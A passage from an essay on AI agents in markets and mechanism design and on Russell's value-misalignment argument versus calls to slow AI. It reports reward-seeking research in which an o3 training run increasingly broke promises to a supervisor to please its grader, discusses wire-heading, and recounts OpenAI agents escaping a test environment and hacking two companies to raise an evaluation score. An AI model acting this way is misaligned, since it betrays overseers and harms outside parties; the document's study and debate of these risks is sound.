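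Their best evidence came from poker. In January 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that they had essentially solved two-player limit Texas hold'em, a version with fixed bet sizes. Their program played against itself repeatedly. At each decision it kept a tally of "regret", meaning how much better each alternative would have done, and chose actions with high regret more often. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of all this play approaches an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. The program's final strategy was so close to equilibrium that a lifetime of play would not be enough to beat it with statistical confidence. Programs have since beaten professionals at no-limit poker, against one opponent in 2017 and five in 2019, though nobody has solved those games in the same sense.

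Most agents fall well short of this, which creates an odd problem for their designers. Parkes and Wellman illustrate it with an agent that has limited foresight and serves its designer better when its reward differs from the designer's true goal. Suppose a robot collects objects and can plan only three steps ahead. A valuable object lies ten steps away down a corridor, and a nearly worthless one keeps reappearing beside the robot. If the reward is the value collected, the robot has no reason to enter the corridor. If the designer adds a small bonus for visiting places the robot has not been lately, it wanders down the corridor and finds the valuable object. The robot then collects more by the designer's own measure, though it would not need the bonus if it had unlimited foresight.

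A badly chosen reward can do harm, a problem called value misalignment. Parkes gave an example in *The unintended consequences of rationality*, an interview Harvard SEAS published the day the review came out. A self-driving car told to reach the city as quickly as possible might weigh the time saved against the chance of getting caught and run red lights.

### A mediator for the prisoner's dilemma

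Parkes and Wellman are most original when they discuss the rules for interactions between agents. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules so that self-interested agents produce a desired result. Their example is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 4, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational players both defect and get 1 each.

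Now add a mediator, a program that either player may ask to choose on their behalf. If both hand over their play, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one does, it defects for that player. The first player's payoffs become:

| First player's choice | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other uses the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Use the mediator | 6 | 1 | 4 |

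Using the mediator is never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other player uses it too. It is always better than cooperating directly. Economists call such a choice weakly dominant. If both players use the mediator, each gets 4 without having to trust the other.

The players must trust the mediator to follow its published rule and to have the power to carry out the moves. That is easier to arrange between programs than between people, since a program can hand over control completely and the other side may be able to inspect the mediator's code. Using the mediator is only weakly better than defecting, because a player who is certain that the other will defect gets 1 either way, so two pessimists can still both defect.

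### Auctions, false names and fresh starts

Search advertising shows what happens when the rules are poor. In the first auctions, in the late 1990s, advertisers paid what they bid for each click. Suppose two advertisers each value a click at $2. The top position brings 200 clicks an hour and the second brings 100, and the minimum bid is 5 cents. The advertisers outbid each other a cent at a time until the top position costs a little over a dollar. At that price, one of them earns more by dropping to 5 cents and taking second place. The rival then drops to 6 cents, and the bidding starts again. Advertisers used software to repeat this cycle all day.

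Search companies moved to second-price auctions, in which an advertiser pays only enough to beat the next-highest bid. A small change to a bid therefore doesn't affect what the advertiser pays per click unless it changes the ad's position. With a single item for sale, it is best to bid what the item is worth to you. With several positions, a lower bid can be more profitable. If a click is worth $10 to you and your rivals bid $8 and $2, bidding $10 wins the top position at $8 a click, for a profit of $400 on 200 clicks. Bidding $5 wins the second position at $2 a click, for a profit of $1,440 if that position brings 180 clicks.

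According to the revelation principle in economics, whatever strategic agents can achieve under one set of rules, a designer can also achieve under rules that make it in everyone's interest to report their preferences truthfully, because the system does the strategic work for them. Parkes told Harvard SEAS that internet advertising had put this theory into practice, with advertisers stating their budgets and goals and the platform's algorithms working out the strategy.

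Software agents can also pretend to be several people more easily than human bidders can. Suppose an auctioneer sells two items and charges each winner the loss that their presence causes the other bidders. Under this rule, bidders normally do best by bidding honestly. A rival bids $8 for the pair, which is worth $10 to you. If you bid honestly, you win and pay $8. If you instead bid $9 for one item under one name and $9 for the other under a second name, both names win. Neither pays anything, because if either one were absent, the other would still outbid the rival.

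Reputation systems have a similar weakness. An agent that cheats its customers can drop its name and return as a newcomer with a clean record. A market can protect itself by treating every newcomer with suspicion or charging for entry, but both measures also penalize honest newcomers.

### Three objections to the theory

Parkes and Wellman did not expect AIs to be fully rational. Parkes said in the interview that perfect rationality would almost surely be unachievable in many complex settings. Their argument requires only that machines come close enough to it for the theory to be useful. Parkes added that *machina economicus* may need economic theories of its own.

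They also recognised that agents might never reach an equilibrium, because it may be too hard to compute, or there may be several and no way to agree on one. Rules like the mediator's help by giving each agent a dominant strategy, so it does not have to predict what the others will do. Where no such rules exist, researchers can pit many strategies against one another in simulation and see which survive, an approach Wellman helped develop.

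The third gap is law and people, which the review barely covers. Markets of AIs will operate under legal systems and will include humans, who do not behave like *machina economicus*. Parkes mentioned the effects on work and the wider economy as a matter for economists and policymakers. That is reasonable for a six-page review, but recent experiments suggest that many of the problems arise in these areas.

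### Markets of AI agents

Ten years later, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), which Horvitz co-authored, simulated a market run by language models. AI assistants bought meals or building work for customers, and other agents sold for the businesses. A customer's utility was the value of a suitable purchase minus its price. When the search tool returned the three best matches to each assistant, the strongest models came close to the best possible result.

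They did worse with realistic search, and worse still when they had more options. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total utility fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, by 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Every model accepted the first offer it received 60 to 100 percent of the time, and a business gained 10 to 30 times more from answering first than third. Bansal and colleagues call this "satisficing", Herbert Simon's word for settling on the first acceptable option.

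Stopping after one sample can be rational, as the table of mental samples shows, but only if waiting has a downside. Here the customer's utility included no penalty for delay, so the agents had no reason to stop early, yet they did. A market full of such agents would reward fast replies over good food. All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. But a designer who had assumed *machina economicus* would have built the wrong market for these agents. A market that collected all the offers before showing them to the assistant would suit them better.

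In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods for 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then bargained without further instructions. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, some people got the strong model Claude Opus 4.5 and others the weaker Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. The people with the weaker agent did not notice the disadvantage and rated their deals as fair as everyone else did.

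Parkes had imagined agents that learn what people want by asking them to compare options, such as two houses, until the agent knows enough to buy. Claude's interviews lasted under ten minutes, and one employee ended up with a duplicate of a snowboard he already owned. The unequal bargains are more troubling, because participants who cannot tell they are losing have no reason to demand a better agent or better rules. Anthropic adds that legal frameworks for agents that trade on people's behalf do not yet exist.

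In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) extend Parkes and Wellman's programme to a whole economy. They classify markets of AI agents by whether they were designed or grew without a plan, and by how easily problems in them can spread to the human economy. They expect that, without a change of course, an unplanned market will emerge that is highly exposed to the human economy. As a warning, they cite the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in US share prices. They propose auctions to allocate resources, separate currencies for agents to partly insulate the human economy, and credentials that other agents can check, which would also make it harder for agents to use false names or start again under new ones.

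But somebody has to impose such rules, and Tomašev and colleagues note that no single actor controls how open the agent economy is to the human one. If only one company walls off its agents from the human economy, it loses business to the others. The companies therefore face a prisoner's dilemma of their own, and so far they have no mediator.

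## Machines with the wrong objectives, and who should decide

In the summer of 2015, Stuart Russell and fifteen scholars who wrote to *Science* all took the possibility of very large-scale harm from AI seriously, but they disagreed about its source. In Bohannon's one-page interview for the journal, Russell worried about machines that skilfully pursue the wrong objective, while the scholars' letter that September focused on the companies, armies and governments that decide which machines to build.

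### Russell's one page

Russell was hard to dismiss as an outsider because he and Peter Norvig of Google had written the field's standard textbook. According to the introduction to *Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer* (2015), he had also joined a research centre at Cambridge in 2014 as its AI expert on "risks that could lead to human extinction".

He told Bohannon that the fundamental risk was value misalignment. Sophos News' *Artificial Intelligence expert likens AI dangers to nuclear weapons* quotes him defining this as AI systems having objectives "that don't take into account all the elements that humans care about". Such a system can do harm without breaking down or turning hostile. Suppose a program manages a valley's irrigation and its objective counts only the harvest. Taking 30 percent of the river yields a harvest worth 60, taking 60 percent yields 90, and taking all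 of it yields 95. The water left for fishing and drinking is worth 50, 40 and 0 to the people in the valley, so the true totals are 110, 130 and 95. A crude program that considers only the first two plans picks the second, which happens to be the best for everyone. A better program also finds the third plan and drains the river for a harvest worth 5 more. The incomplete objective does no damage until the program is capable enough to find that plan.

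Russell compared AI with nuclear technology, which first attracted people as an "inexhaustible supply of energy". He said unlimited intelligence also seems wonderful until one thinks of the risks. Disaster could come in several ways, he thought, such as companies or countries racing for a technological advantage, or people slowly coming to depend on machines until they could do little for themselves.

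Some of Russell's critics thought human-level AI would never arrive. He compared them to a driver heading for a cliff who thinks, "Let's hope I run out of gas soon!" The field was spending a great deal of money and talent on building such AI, so it could hardly count on failure to keep people safe. This is a good answer to those critics, but it is weaker against people who think human-level AI is just a long way off, because a driver a thousand miles from the cliff can reasonably wait to see more of the road.

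Russell had addressed the question of timing in a comment for Edge, a website where scientists debate ideas. He recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared that nobody would ever extract useful energy from atoms, and that less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that experts can be wrong when they rule out a breakthrough. It also shows that a breakthrough can leave some time to prepare, since the first atomic bomb came almost twelve years after Szilard's idea.

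Russell wanted to change how AI researchers think about their subject. He said students should learn to treat human values the way nuclear fusion researchers treat containment. Fusion researchers see holding the hot plasma in place as part of making a reactor work, not as an ethical extra. But the comparison makes AI's problem look easier than it is. When plasma escapes its magnetic field, it cools and the reaction stops, so the engineers know at once that they have failed. The irrigation program's failure would be harder to notice because it would report a record harvest.

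### Learning values by watching people

Russell had made a fuller technical argument in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* in April 2015. He said the field's goal should be AI that is "provably aligned" with human values, and admitted that the phrase was deliberately provocative.

Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes a person's behaviour and works out which score the person seems to be trying to raise, rather than learning how to raise a score it is given. In his example, a household robot sees its owner get out of bed, grind coffee beans, steam milk, and then look happy. The robot should conclude that coffee is part of what people value in the morning. Books, films and news reports would supply many more examples, including who wins medals and who goes to jail.

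The difficulty is that many different scores can explain the same behaviour. The owner may want coffee, caffeine in any form, or ten minutes away from the children. People also do things they would rather not do, and a robot that watched a smoker might infer that smoking was one of the smoker's goals. Russell accepted that a machine would miss some things and that people disagree among themselves. He hoped for a proof that a machine that had the basics right could not do much harm.

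He took air traffic control as a model for the proof itself. Engineers cannot predict exactly what an aeroplane will do, but they can describe a generous range of possible movements and prove that no two planes collide as long as both stay within it. Russell acknowledged that this approach might fail in AI. Alan Turing showed that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and similar limits apply to many other questions about programs. A system that can rewrite itself into any other program may therefore be impossible to check. Russell also discussed "wire-heading", in which a machine tampers with the source of its score instead of earning the score. The Atari-playing program of 2015 could not do this because it could act only inside the game, but with a robot arm it might be able to reach the console.

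He was more optimistic about business. A domestic robot that cooked the cat because the fridge was empty would ruin its maker's sales, so companies had a "huge economic incentive" to get values right. That incentive applies to harms the customer can see, but it is weaker when a machine pleases its buyer while harming someone else, or has hidden faults.

### Models that aim for the grade

Developers of language models use reinforcement learning heavily, with an automated grader that scores the model's work. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that pursues their intent behaves the same as one that pursues the grader's approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish the two.

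They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership prefers finishing the task. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model can finish only by breaking a promise it has made to a supervisor. If what the grader supposedly rewards makes no difference to the model, both copies should break the promise about equally often. If the model follows the leadership, the first copy should break it less often than the second.

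Højmark and colleagues ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. The early version broke its promise 40 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24 percent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. The model also increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers across 14 coding tests about matters as trivial as quotation mark style, though the strength of the trend varied from test to test.

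The run had no safety training, so these numbers do not apply to the o3 that the public used. But Højmark and colleagues offer a general explanation. Working out what the grader rewards helps a model score well in almost every training exercise, so more training should favour models that do it. Safety training may not remove the habit, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards also gets full marks in safety training.

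This supports Russell's diagnosis and makes his remedy harder. In 2015 he could say it would be relatively easy to prove that the Atari program would never change its goal, because programmers had written the goal down. Nobody programmed o3 with the goal of pleasing its grader at the expense of its developers. Russell's worry about scores is also no longer hypothetical. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation.

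### The September letter

Didier, Duan and colleagues (2015) replied to the special section with *Acknowledging AI's dark side*, published on 4 September. None of the fifteen was a computer scientist. Seven worked in philosophy departments or institutes, four in centres for science policy and innovation, two in departments that study science and technology as social activities, one in education and one in liberal arts. They came from China, France, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, and included Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, and Andrew Stirling, who studies how societies choose between technologies.

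Didier and colleagues thought the section leaned toward optimism. In response to Russell's proposal about training, they argued that better-trained researchers cannot offset the incentives that markets and armies create. They also objected to Jordan and Mitchell's closing call to maximize the benefits of machine learning. Most people have no say in what researchers build, so Didier and colleagues wanted to ask instead whether to slow AI down until they have one.

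Even if Russell's programme succeeded completely, and every graduate could build a machine that reliably pursues the objective it is given, a company would still decide whose wishes go into that objective. It would also still lose customers if it spent an extra year on being careful. A perfectly aligned weapon would do what the army using it wants. A researcher who objected could resign, but somebody else would take the job. The villagers downstream of the irrigation program might get their river back only if somebody had consulted them.

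A dispute in 2026 came close to this scenario. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic's scruples about how others used its technology immediately gave its competitors an opening. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that OpenAI and Google were then said to be negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Nearly a thousand of their employees signed a letter urging them to resist.

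### Checking the charges

The complaint about optimism is fairly well supported. Russell's interview, which fills one of the section's 31 pages, is the only piece mainly about catastrophic risk, though the editors raised the question of human control in their introduction. Horvitz and Mulligan's piece on privacy takes up three more pages, so four of the 31 are mainly about dangers.

Didier and colleagues were less accurate in treating the military as a prominent theme of the section. The military appears mainly in the two news pieces, through Ellie's military funding and Russell's remarks on weapons. The Policy Forum and the reviews cover subjects such as depression, translation, poker and advertising. Didier and colleagues could more fairly have complained that the section covered the military too little.

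Didier and colleagues also complained that no political scientists or scholars of technology policy had contributed. But one contributor, Deirdre Mulligan, is a lawyer and a professor at Berkeley's School of Information who had worked for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington group that campaigns on internet policy. She later became a deputy chief technology officer in the White House. She and Horvitz wrote about what employers, insurers and others may do with personal data. Didier and colleagues described the gap wrongly, but it was real, because no one in the section examined who steers AI research or whether it should go more slowly.

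The letter seems to have received no reply in print. PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical literature, doesn't link to one. Russell would have had a good answer. He had named competition between companies and between countries as a route to disaster, and he could have asked how a slowdown would help if nobody used the time to learn how to build safe machines. Even if a parliament of all humanity voted to forbid models like the late version of o3, it would still need researchers to detect them.

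### Weapons that choose their targets

Russell was already close to the scholars' position on autonomous weapons. An armed drone that finds and kills people without human oversight can be dangerous even if its objective is exactly what its owner intended, so better alignment would not protect people from the owner. Russell raised this concern with diplomats at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in April 2015, and told Bohannon about it. That summer, Sophos News wrote that the UN process might lead to a ban before such weapons arrived.

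Armies are already using autonomous weapons in conflicts that include those in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, before countries have agreed on rules for them. On 21 November 2026, after more than ten years of talks, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on these weapons. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the convention requires consensus. The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the text uses "elaborate" because some countries would not accept "negotiate".

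This supports what Didier and colleagues wrote about military incentives, but it is also a problem for their remedy. Far more countries had a say in Geneva than in any AI company's plans, and most of them agreed, but a few arms-producing countries could still block the result. Some observers now want to move the talks to a forum without the consensus rule. That might produce a binding treaty, although the countries with the most advanced weapons could decline to join.

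### Slowing down, then and now

When the September letter appeared, slowing AI was a fringe proposal. Signers of the January open letter had asked for research on safety. Regulating basic AI research looked infeasible and misdirected to Russell, who wanted the field to change its goals instead. His view then shifted. In slides for a January 2017 conference, posted on the Future of Life Institute's website (2017), he answered the objection that nobody can control research with "Yes, we can: we don't genetically engineer humans".

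In October 2025 Russell signed a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at practically all mental tasks. The signers wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports building it. The first condition reflects Russell's old concern, and the second is very nearly what Didier and colleagues had asked for ten years earlier.

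By then, the head of a leading AI company had also told Russell that the companies were in an arms race that none of them could leave and only government could stop. Whitworth reports in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* that Russell said chief executives who tried to slow down would "just get replaced". Russell did not name the executive, so nobody can check the story, but others in the industry soon described the problem in public.

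On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Automated development means AI systems building better ones. The signers wanted to be able to slow down if it ever becomes necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

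These people are much like the researchers Russell had hoped to train. They know the risks, they work where the most powerful systems are made, and some are senior executives. They still concluded that they needed a government, which is strong evidence for the scholars' side of the argument about training.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further than the employees. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and independent evaluators working inside the companies. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI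 systems, and provide for pacing the most advanced development generally.

Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks it would be infeasible, would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and would delay great benefits. The last point is personal because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Anyone who wants to wait for humanity's consent has to account for such deaths. Amodei's case also depends on his belief that companies can build AI safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without giving an argument, and the o3 results are a reason to want one.

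Amodei wants to use the extra time for safety work, under rules that democratic governments and the industry develop together, while the September scholars wanted it so that the people affected could take part in the decision. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) is closer to the scholars' view. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but points out that Amodei's September proposals all suit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He is especially doubtful about the evaluators. He writes that bank supervisors have power because the government sends them, whereas evaluators who sit in a company's offices and earn a fraction of its staff's pay will eventually apply for jobs there.

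Amodei's November outline partly answers this objection, because it would require evaluators by law. It does not answer Karpf's broader objection that an industry should not design its own regulation. The public could have a larger say through elected legislatures, but people in Bengal or Bolivia would have no vote on an American law, even though the same models will affect them. The signers of the October 2025 statement also did not specify how to measure strong public support, or in which countries.
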